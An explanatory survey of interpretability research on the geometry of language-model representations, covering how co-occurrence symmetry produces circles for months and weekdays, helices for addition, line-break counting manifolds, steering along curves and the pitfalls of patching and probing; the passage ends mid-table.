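A language model is trained only to predict text, without a map or labels marking December and January as neighbours. Several theories from 2025 and 2026 attribute the circles, timelines and maps in the model's representations to regularities in the text. The most complete derivation, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), starts from counts of which words appear near each other.

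### From word counts to vectors

Karkada and colleagues work with word embeddings such as word2vec's, because exact formulas describe what their training produces. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear together within a short window of text, and P_i and P_j the overall frequencies of the two words. The normalised co-occurrence is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

The product P_i P_j is the rate at which words i and j would appear together by chance. M_ij is therefore zero for unrelated words and positive for words that appear together more often than chance predicts. If "ski" and "December" appear together at twice the chance rate, M_ij is (2 − 1)/1.5, or about 0.67.

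Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training word2vec approximately amounts to finding vectors whose dot products reproduce this table. These vectors can be built from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word. Multiplying it by the table scales every number by the same factor, called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives every word one coordinate. An embedding with few dimensions keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

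The theory then assumes that, for words such as the months, M depends only on the interval between them. M is therefore the same for January and February as for November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. With this symmetry, each row of the months' table is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a table is a circulant matrix, and its eigenvectors are always sines and cosines.

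### An example with seven weekdays

Suppose the entry of M for two days of the week is 1 if they are the same day, 0.6 if they are one day apart, 0.3 if they are two apart and 0.1 if they are three apart, the largest gap possible because the week wraps around. If the columns run from Monday to Sunday, Monday's row is 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, and Tuesday's is 0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3.

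Take a wave that completes k cycles in a week, so that day j has the value cos(2πkj/7). Multiplying it by the table gives each day a weighted sum of the values of all seven days. The two days at distance d on either side have equal weights. Since cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b, their two values add up to the middle day's own value times 2 cos(2πkd/7). The whole sum is therefore the day's own value times a number that is the same for every day:

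λ_k = 1 + 2 [0.6 cos(2πk/7) + 0.3 cos(4πk/7) + 0.1 cos(6πk/7)]

So the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_k. The sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue, which is why every eigenvalue after the constant vector's occurs twice.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Share of non-constant variance | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 3.00, once | – | – |
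| 1 | 1.43, twice | 72% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.32, twice | 16% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.25, twice | 12% | 0.27 |

The constant eigenvector gives all days the same coordinate and disappears when we subtract the average. The leading pair gives day j the coordinates 0.64 cos(2πj/7) and 0.64 sin(2πj/7), which spaces the days evenly around a circle in calendar order. The faster waves bend the ring out of this plane, so it is only approximately a circle in the full space. For months, the wave with two cycles per year produces the saddle shape in three-dimensional plots.

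The slowest wave leads because M falls as the gap grows. Neighbouring days have similar values in a slow wave, so their contributions add up, whereas in a fast wave they partly cancel. If M were largest for days half a week apart, a faster wave would lead and the days would appear in a different order around the circle.

The leading pair's 72 per cent share also depends on the diagonal entries, which give the value for each day with itself. Raising these from 1 to 1.5 adds 0.5 to every eigenvalue, which leaves the waves in the same order but cuts the pair's share to 55 per cent. This matters for real text, where Karkada and colleagues find that the curve that fits the other entries does not fit the diagonal ones.

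### Years, places and linear probes

Historical time has two ends, so the table for years does not wrap around. Karkada and colleagues solve this case by assuming that co-occurrence decays exponentially with the interval, as exp(−Δx/σ), which fits the Wikipedia counts for both months and years. The coordinates are again sines and cosines, but the number of cycles between the two ends is no longer whole. The amplitude of a wave with frequency k is

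a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

so faster waves are weaker. The first two coordinates draw an open arc, and the later ones add ripples to it.

For places on a regular grid, the coordinates are waves across the map. American states don't lie on a grid, so Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically from a table in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two states' centres. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country.

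The theory also explains why linear probes can recover places and dates. A linear probe adds up waves, and enough waves can approximate a quantity that increases linearly, such as the year. If the slow waves come first, the probe's squared error falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of coordinates it uses and D is the number of dimensions of the concept. Halving this bound takes about twice as many coordinates for years and four times as many for places. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's observation that a few directions were enough to predict the order of the items, but predicting exact values took many more.

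### Tests against real embeddings and models

Karkada and colleagues computed M from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They compared the predicted shapes with word embeddings from the same text and with residual stream activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They gave Gemma prompts such as "The month of the year is January". In both the embeddings and the activations, the months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed a rippled curve. The states' leading coordinates changed gradually across the map in both, and also in EmbeddingGemma, which turns whole texts into vectors.

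The evidence for these matches is mainly side-by-side plots. The theory usually predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly, but not their absolute sizes. The map leaves out Gemma's strongest component because it separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. Some of the deviations support the theory, since they occur where the text breaks the symmetry. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which a great many Wikipedia articles cover, and "May" is out of place among the word embeddings of the months because it is also a verb.

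In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured how often pairs of months co-occur in a separate corpus of 17 million words. Replacing each pair's co-occurrence with the average for pairs the same number of months apart accounted for 87 per cent of the variation. The predicted positions matched the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. Shuffling the month labels reduced this to 0.35.

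Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, two chords occur together about as often as the pair produced by transposing or inverting both. Given this symmetry, the theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords, and embeddings computed from the chorales matched that prediction with a cosine of 0.98. For ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chords, the cosine was 0.91, but this is a weaker test because they derived the prediction from ChordBERT's own activations instead of from chord counts.

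In a more surprising experiment, Karkada and colleagues set every entry of M for a pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. This removed the direct evidence of which months are neighbours, but an embedding with 1,000 dimensions still arranged them in a circle in the right order. The order came from the months' associations with other words, such as "ski" with December and "beach" with August. Adding ten seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to restore the order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

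The proposed explanation is that the time of year affects many words. If N words are seasonal, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, while the experiment changes only 144 entries in the table. This suggests that the circle comes from the seasons more than from the months themselves. The abstract says the experiment removes all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the appendix describes changing the table instead. A sentence that mentions December, January and skiing would still count towards the link between each month and skiing, so deleting the sentences would be a harder test.

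### When a concept forces a shape

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) starts from the concept instead of the text. It defines a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For example, the values of hue are angles on the colour wheel, and the distance between two years is the difference between their dates.

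Their first hypothesis is that each value has exactly one direction in activation space, that no two values share a direction, and that a small change in the value changes the direction only slightly. If the set of values is also compact (roughly, bounded and including its endpoints), a standard theorem implies that the reverse mapping is continuous. The directions then form a manifold with the same topology as the concept. An interval becomes an unbroken curve, a circle becomes a closed loop, and seven separate values become seven points.

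Wrapping all numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1 once around a circle turns a line into a loop without using any point twice. Including 1 makes this impossible, because 1 would land on the same point as 0.

Topology does not determine lengths. The second hypothesis is that the cosine similarity between the vectors for two nearby values is a decreasing function g of d², where d is the distance between the values in the concept. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so for a small step it is approximately −2g′(0)d². A small step of size d in the concept therefore has length of about √(−2g′(0)) d on the manifold. Longer paths are made up of many small steps, so distances along the manifold are proportional to distances in the concept, even if the manifold bends.

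Modell and colleagues tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. The years fell in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but distances were not proportional because recent years were farther apart. When the researchers replaced the year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, counting back from GPT-2's release, the correlation between the distances rose to 0.99. They chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. For dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, the correlation with ordinary calendar distance reached 0.97, but only after projection onto a few leading components.

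The theory cannot predict whether a concept is continuous for a model. Weekdays could be seven points on a continuous cycle of time, or seven separate values. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined Llama-3.1-8B's activations for weekdays in tens of thousands of web excerpts and found seven clusters with nothing between them. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If weekdays are seven separate values, Modell and colleagues' theorem about topology predicts only seven points and does not explain why they form a ring. The symmetry argument does explain the ring, because it does not assume that there are values between the days.

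The two accounts also explain the ripples differently. Modell and colleagues suggest that a curve bends through extra dimensions because this lets later layers compute more functions of the value by linear projection. Karkada and colleagues find ripples in word embeddings, which have no later layers, so ripples can form without this benefit, though it may strengthen them in a language model.

### Superposition and correlated features

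Superposition means that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others, an effect called interference. In the standard account, interference is noise. For example, four features fit into two dimensions if their directions point east, west, north and south. When only the east feature is active, the reading for west is −1, and a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes it. This arrangement works if features are rarely active together, but the account does not explain why months would be arranged in calendar order.

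Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied what happens when features are correlated. They recorded which of 10,000 words occur in each of about 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text, and trained a network to compress this record into fewer numbers and rebuild it. The rebuilt value for word i is

f̂_i = ReLU( |w_i|² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i )

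where f_j is 1 if word j is present and 0 otherwise, w_j is its direction and b_i is a constant. The sum over the other words is the interference. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of "December" raises the value for "Christmas", which is usually correct. The ReLU and a negative b_i suppress most false alarms. For 81 per cent of the test chunks that contained "Beatles", the network rebuilt the word better from the chunk than when "Beatles" was the only word in the input.

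With 1,000 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the months formed a circle that matched the main pattern in the raw counts. In a smaller test with twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, the arrangement depended on the number of dimensions. The features formed a circle with fewer than six dimensions and opposite pairs with six to ten. With twelve, each feature had its own direction. The network can also use smaller weights when features share directions, so weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours sharing.

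This theory conflicts with Karkada and colleagues' theory when there are many dimensions. A network that must reconstruct each word separately loses the circle once it has enough dimensions, while an embedding that must match the co-occurrence table keeps it, because the circle is in the table. Next-token prediction differs from both tasks, but a language model has far more features to represent than dimensions, so it is probably in the compressed range, where both theories predict a circle.

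Prieto and colleagues also show that a map can arise because a task needs coordinates, even without any correlations. They trained a network to identify the direction of one American city from another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more than any others. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities left out of its training, with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the two coordinate directions and averaging out the rest lowered the network's accuracy from 97.9 to 93.2 per cent, while removing those two lowered it to 22.4 per cent.

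### What a predicted shape leaves open

A geometric structure in a model, such as a map or a circle, can come from the text or from the demands of a task, and its presence alone doesn't show which. If word counts predict a shape, finding it in a model shows that the model learned those statistics, but not that any later layer uses it. Word embeddings, for example, contain the circle of months but compute nothing with it.

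A language model could still use a circle it acquired this way. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, report that Llama-3.1-8B, whose months do form a circle, finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The shape may also belong to a different concept than the one being studied. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested shapes for quantities in two-digit arithmetic and attributed 81 per cent of the shapes to related quantities.

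The symmetry derivation rests on assumptions that real text meets only in part. Its exact formulas require evenly spaced words, and its simplest version requires a table without negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues prove a version that allows negative eigenvalues, but it requires the symmetry to hold for a table that can be computed only from the whole vocabulary. Concepts without a natural spacing need a different argument. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* provides one for categories, assuming that words closer together in a taxonomy co-occur more often. Under that assumption, the leading eigenvectors separate broad branches first and then finer ones.

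The larger gap is between word embeddings and transformers, because the theory doesn't cover how a transformer uses context. A word embedding has one vector for "May", while Gemma moves its representation of "May" to the month's place on the circle over successive layers if the prompt makes clear that it is a month. Counts of word pairs are also a poor description of what a language model trains on. Nearly every long sequence of words occurs only once and has a single continuation, so two long contexts rarely share a next word. *Beyond Co-occurence* studies how training can still discover that "red" is more like "blue" than like "circle".

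Co-occurrence is symmetric and places Sunday and Tuesday equally close to Monday. A model that has to name the day after Monday must therefore learn the direction around the circle of weekdays from something else.

These accounts do not explain some of the geometry found in language models. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2 long lists of random numbers and found that its activations lay on smooth curves corresponding to the mean and spread of the list. The model had to infer both from the prompt, so they could not come directly from word counts in the training text. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports geometric structure even in models that memorise isolated facts with no statistical regularities to exploit, and leaves the cause open.

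## Tests of whether the model uses the geometry

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the properties that a probe can decode. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated both steps until no linear probe could recover the property. They then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting missing words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions.

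Researchers test whether the shape of a property's representation matters by moving an activation to another point on that shape and checking whether the output changes to match. Removing the property can't show whether the shape matters.

### Weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on circles. Any two unrelated features span a plane, so they first had to define when a plane holds a single feature. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift makes its two coordinates statistically independent, as with latitude and longitude, or splits it into parts that are never active together, as with dog breeds that each have their own direction. A circle meets neither condition. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a first coordinate of 0.6, its second must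 be 0.8 or −0.8, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

A sparse autoencoder needs many features to rebuild a circle, and features from the same circle tend to point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped features by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They found circles for weekdays and months in both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and a circle for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small.

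Engels and colleagues then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B calendar arithmetic problems, ablated the representation of the day or month, and wrote a point on the circle in its place. If the question is which day is two days after Monday, writing in Thursday's point should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. They concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

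The test doesn't fully support this conclusion. It shows that later layers read the day from the circle's plane, but not what they do with it. Writing in Thursday in effect changes the question, and the model would then answer "Saturday" whether it moved two steps around the circle or converted Thursday to 4, added 2 and converted 6 back to a day. Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the second kind of method for months, adding them as ordinary numbers.

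### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make a claim about the computation itself. They studied GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B and report that these models represent a number on a generalised helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, while four pairs of coordinates go around circles, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100:

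activation for a ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C places these nine coordinates in the residual stream. According to the proposed algorithm, called Clock, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. For 27 + 38, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 38 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
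| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | last digit 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 136.8° | 234° | 65 |

The slowest circle, with period 100, would identify 65 without the others, but it places 64 and 66 only 3.6 degrees away. Those neighbors are 36 degrees away on the circle with period 10 and on the opposite side of the circle with period 2, so the faster circles can correct small errors. All four circles give 65 and 165 the same angles, so only the straight coordinate distinguishes them.

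Adding angles takes more than adding vectors. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 38 is at (0.31, −0.95). Their sum points straight down, to 270 degrees, which is the position of 7.5. A rotation instead requires products of the coordinates:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95) ≈ −1

The matching formula for the sine gives 0, and (−1, 0) is the position of 5. An MLP can approximate such products because its neurons apply a nonlinear function to sums. For example, (x + y)² − (x − y)² equals 4xy.

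Kantamneni and Tegmark found that helices also describe the outputs of influential attention heads and MLPs, and the inputs to individual neurons. They tested their account with interventions. They describe the helix as strongly causally implicated in addition and subtraction, and causally relevant to multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic.

The evidence seems stronger for the helix than for the rotation. Writing in a different number has the same ambiguity as writing in a different weekday. An MLP output at the helix position of the sum shows where the answer is, but not how the MLP computed it. Kumar and colleagues mention a competing account, in which addition relies on many neurons that each apply a simple heuristic.

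### Counting the characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The task requires counting the characters since the last line break, inferring the line width from earlier lines, and comparing the remaining space with the length of the next word. None of these quantities appears in the input, because the model receives tokens without their lengths. Counts of neighbouring words, which can explain the circle of months, therefore can't directly explain the geometry that represents these quantities.

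In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum.", would add ten characters, including the space before it, so it doesn't fit. The model gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations at each character count. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher using only the probe might have concluded that the counts lay along a straight line.

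For the first test, they ablated the leading dimensions of this subspace in one early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Ablating random subspaces of the same size served as the control. For the second test, they made the model register a different count c in the "aluminum" prompt:

new activation = old activation − average at the true count + average at count c

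Changing only the six-dimensional part in three adjacent early layers, at the last two tokens, was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

To detect that the end of the line is near, the model has to compare the character count with the line width. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads do this. The query comes from the current token and contains the count, and the key comes from an earlier line break and contains the width.

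In a simplified version with one circle, a count of i characters lies at an angle of 2i degrees and a width of k characters at 2k degrees. The dot product of the two vectors is cos(2(k − i)), which is largest when the line is full. If the head first rotates the count by 10 degrees, the dot product becomes cos(2(k − i − 5)) and peaks when five characters remain. The peak stays at five remaining characters for any width, such as 45 characters out of 50 or 75 out of 80.

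If the counts lay on a straight line, the head couldn't measure how close a line of text is to its end, because it could only multiply the current character count by the line width. A line of text with 60 of 80 characters would score 4,800 and one with 45 of 50 would score 2,250, even though the second is much closer to its end.

The real curve has more than two dimensions, which makes the match sharper. Unlike an arbitrary curve, it also has a shape that a linear map can slide along itself. This works for curves built from sines and cosines because the map can rotate each pair of coordinates separately.

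*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a later version of the paper, reports that the directions for count and width in the residual stream are most similar when the count equals the width, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices transform these directions, the maximum similarity is about 1 and occurs at counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

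The output of a single boundary head does not determine how many characters remain on the line, because it rises and falls as the line fills up. For example, the head discussed in most detail gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the distances in the relevant range. Gurnee and colleagues also ablated and edited this representation of the remaining space, which again changed the predicted line breaks.

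Near the end of the model, it represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the two are plotted against each other, the cases that need a line break all fall on one side of a diagonal line, so a single linear boundary can separate them from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues computed a boundary from averages, and it ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't 91 per cent of the time.

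Another test of the mechanism changed only the text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt shifted these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character strings, most had a moderate effect, while a few, mostly related to code, had a large one. Strings that diverted more attention also tended to reduce the probability of a line break more. Because this test doesn't edit the activations, it avoids the objections to interventions discussed below.

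This is the most complete case for a model using a curved representation, because it covers both how several components transform the curve and what happens when researchers move a point on it. But it concerns only one task in one model, and Gurnee and colleagues have not settled how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. A follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, reports that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

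### Steering along the curve

Steering means pushing activations towards a chosen value, usually by adding a vector. This moves them in a straight line. When the activations for weekdays or months form a circle, that line cuts across the empty middle.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (May 2026) compared straight and curved paths. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and took activations from layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages in order. They fitted a second curve to the square roots of the output probabilities, so that ordinary distances between points measure how different two distributions are. For weekdays, both curves are loops, because the model gives most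 of the probability to one day and some of the rest to its neighbours.

The researchers then replaced activations with 50 points along either the curve or the straight line between every pair of answers. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and in some tasks unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer.

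The table gives three measurements. The correlations compare distances between activations, measured along the activation curve or in a straight line, with distances along the output curve. The deviation measures how far the outputs stray from the output curve during steering. For the last pair of columns, the researchers searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve, then measured how well the resulting path matched the activation curve, with the straight line as a baseline.

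| Answers | Correlation: curve | Correlation: straight | Deviation: curve | Deviation: straight | R²: path found from outputs | R²: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Part of the steering result follows from the method. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to output those days along the way. Layer 28 is also close to the output, so activations there mainly represent the answer. The backward search is better evidence because it starts from the outputs, but the researchers confined it to 32 of the 64 dimensions in which they had fitted the activation curve.

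Another experiment used geometry that the model could not have learned in training. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary tokens to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a random walk across it as a prompt. The activations formed a curved sheet, and steering along one of its coordinates moved the predicted position horizontally without changing it vertically. Steering along straight paths again made the predicted position jump.

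Sarfati and colleagues report a similar result for the curves they found in Llama-3.2-1B's activations for lists of random numbers. Starting from activations for lists with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, they tried to make the model predict numbers with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. Moving the activations along the curve kept the predictions close to this target. Moving them in a straight line towards the activations for a mean of 700 reached the right mean but made the standard deviation much too large.

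The task doesn't seem to require a curve. For a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logit of the number x is μx/σ² − x²/2σ² plus a constant. With σ fixed, the logit changes linearly with μ, so a single direction in the final layer could in principle represent every mean. The rescaling step before the logits complicates this and may account for some of the bend. The failure of the straight path is therefore evidence only about how this model represents means.

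### Which quantity a shape belongs to

All these studies assume that the shape belongs to the quantity they manipulate. Kumar and colleagues tested that assumption in the three models where Kantamneni and Tegmark had reported the helix, using addition and multiplication problems with numbers up to 99. They used only activations at the final "=" token and only problems the model solved.

In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit could succeed by detecting 21. Kumar and colleagues listed such related quantities in advance, removed their subspaces from the activations, and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as the quantity's own if the evidence for it increased, and as inherited otherwise.

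Each test covered combinations of a model, a task, a layer, a quantity and one of three ways of preparing the activations. With unprepared activations, the quantity was decodable in 89 per cent of the combinations. In every comparison where one shape was clearly best, that shape was a torus or a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number). This refines Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix without contradicting it.

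Ablating the full subspace that a probe uses lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Ablating only the directions that the shape occupies, at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61 per cent of the full subspace's effect. This share ranged from 32 per cent for addition in Llama to 70 per cent for addition in GPT-J. Most of the largest effects were in the middle layers, which suggests that the shapes do more than prepare the output.

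Ablating a quantity's own shapes was no more likely to affect the output than ablating inherited ones. For 41 per cent of the quantity's own shapes and 42 per cent of the inherited ones, ablation changed the correct answer's logit by at least 0.5 more than a random ablation did. An intervention can therefore affect the output even when the researcher has attributed the shape to the wrong quantity. Only 46 of 1,330 combinations met every criterion for decodability, shape, ownership and effect on the output.

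The control is fairly weak. Five random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions contain about 0.1 per cent of the variance on average, while the directions of a fitted shape should contain much more, so some of the excess effect may come from a larger disturbance. Gurnee and colleagues also used random subspaces as a control, but in their test the damage was concentrated on line breaks, which a large disturbance alone would not explain.

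### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how patching a subspace can change the output even if the model never uses that subspace for the property in question. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −1 for Monday and 1 for Thursday, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 for every ordinary input.

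A researcher patches the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from a Thursday run into a Monday run. The Monday activation is (−1, 0) and the Thursday activation is (1, 0). Their difference, projected onto the diagonal, is (1, 1), so the patched activation is (0, 1). The second coordinate, which is 0 in both original runs, is now 1, and the output changes. The patch has only activated a normally dormant pathway, but the changed output can make the diagonal appear to represent the day. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. It is therefore a warning sign when patching a subspace has a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

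In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the formal definition of the illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept as correct, and that the examples from real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The first point is plausible because a direction that a model really uses can easily have a component that later layers ignore. Finding such a component therefore doesn't prove an illusion, although this doesn't make the toy example wrong.

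The danger is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction changes the output most. Gurnee and colleagues chose their subspace from differences between average activations at different counts, so they moved activations only in directions in which activations normally vary. Wurgaft and colleagues' forward steering has the same protection. Their backward search optimises for the output, but it can use only directions with substantial natural variation. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their random subspaces can't rule out a dormant pathway.

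### Activations outside the normal range

Even if the directions are right, an intervention can create a combination of values that never occurs in practice. For example, when a smooth curve connects seven averages, the points between them may not be normal activations.

Gupta and colleagues fitted such a curve to the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B and moved activations around it at constant speed at layer 2, where the activation should represent the day named in the text and not yet an answer. The output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven weekdays and higher between them. Earlier research had associated low sensitivity with normal activations, so the activations between weekdays are probably outside the normal range.

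The steps might only reflect the vocabulary's seven separate words for the days. When Gupta and colleagues excluded all weekday-related tokens from the output, the pattern weakened but didn't disappear.

They also tested whether points between two days on the ring represent the time of day. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving along the ring barely changed the predicted hour. The difference between late and early times also has a part outside the ring, and moving the same distance along that part shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

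Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes at layer 28, so their results are compatible with those of Wurgaft and colleagues. Near the output, a point between Monday and Tuesday can represent an answer split between the two days, but near the input it doesn't seem to represent anything.

The objection is weaker for character counts. Gurnee and colleagues had data for every whole number from 1 to 150, and a probe's typical error was about five characters, so the activations for neighbouring counts overlap. The curve therefore has no large gaps where an intervention could land.

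### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Causal abstraction is a formal standard for claims that a network carries out an algorithm. The researcher specifies the algorithm's variables and maps each one to part of the network's activations. For the algorithm "add a and b, then output the sum", the researcher might copy the activations thought to encode the sum from a run on 3 + 4 into a run on 1 + 1 and check whether the output becomes 7. If the network and the algorithm agree after all such swaps, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

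In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that this standard is uninformative if the map can be any nonlinear function. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map will then align any network with any algorithm. Their maps achieved perfect agreement on identifying the indirect object of a sentence, even with randomly initialised language models that could not do the task.

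A flexible map can do the computation itself. If the activations contain only a and b, the map can add them, and the sum can be mistaken for something the network represents. Control tasks showed the same problem in probes, which can learn a task that the model doesn't perform. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but could miss variables that the model represents on curves.

Wurgaft and colleagues reply that researchers should fit curves to naturally occurring activations and use positions along those curves as the variables. The map then has to follow the data and can't be chosen just to make the algorithm work, which they say helps rule out degenerate solutions. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the remaining maps are correct. The researchers still choose the variable and the order of its values, and a smooth curve can pass through seven averages in any order.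 Fitting curves with the values in scrambled orders, and fitting them to untrained models, would show how much of the agreement comes from the model.

The explanation of line breaks depends less on this choice, because the matrices that align the count with the width are the model's own weights.

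## How representations change from layer to layer

The same shape can serve different functions near a model's input and near its output, as the ring of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B shows. The stage claim is broader, holding that the whole stack of layers divides into ranges with different functions. Researchers have looked for these ranges by taking the same measurement at every layer without changing any activations.

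### The language pipeline in BERT

Older software for analysing text often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled parts of speech, the next built a parse tree, and later ones identified semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained probes for eight tasks, including parts of speech, dependencies (the links of a parse tree), semantic roles and coreference. Each probe received only the activations of the words it had to label, so any information it had about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

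Tenney and colleagues summarised the depth of each task with two numbers. For the centre of gravity, a probe receives a weighted sum of the activations from all layers, and training chooses the weights s_ℓ, which add up to 1:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s_ℓ

For the expected layer, they trained a series of probes, starting with one that used only the embeddings (layer 0) and giving each further probe one more layer. The gain Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ:

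expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

Here is an invented example with four layers:

| Layer | Score with layers up to this one | Gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | – | 0.05 |
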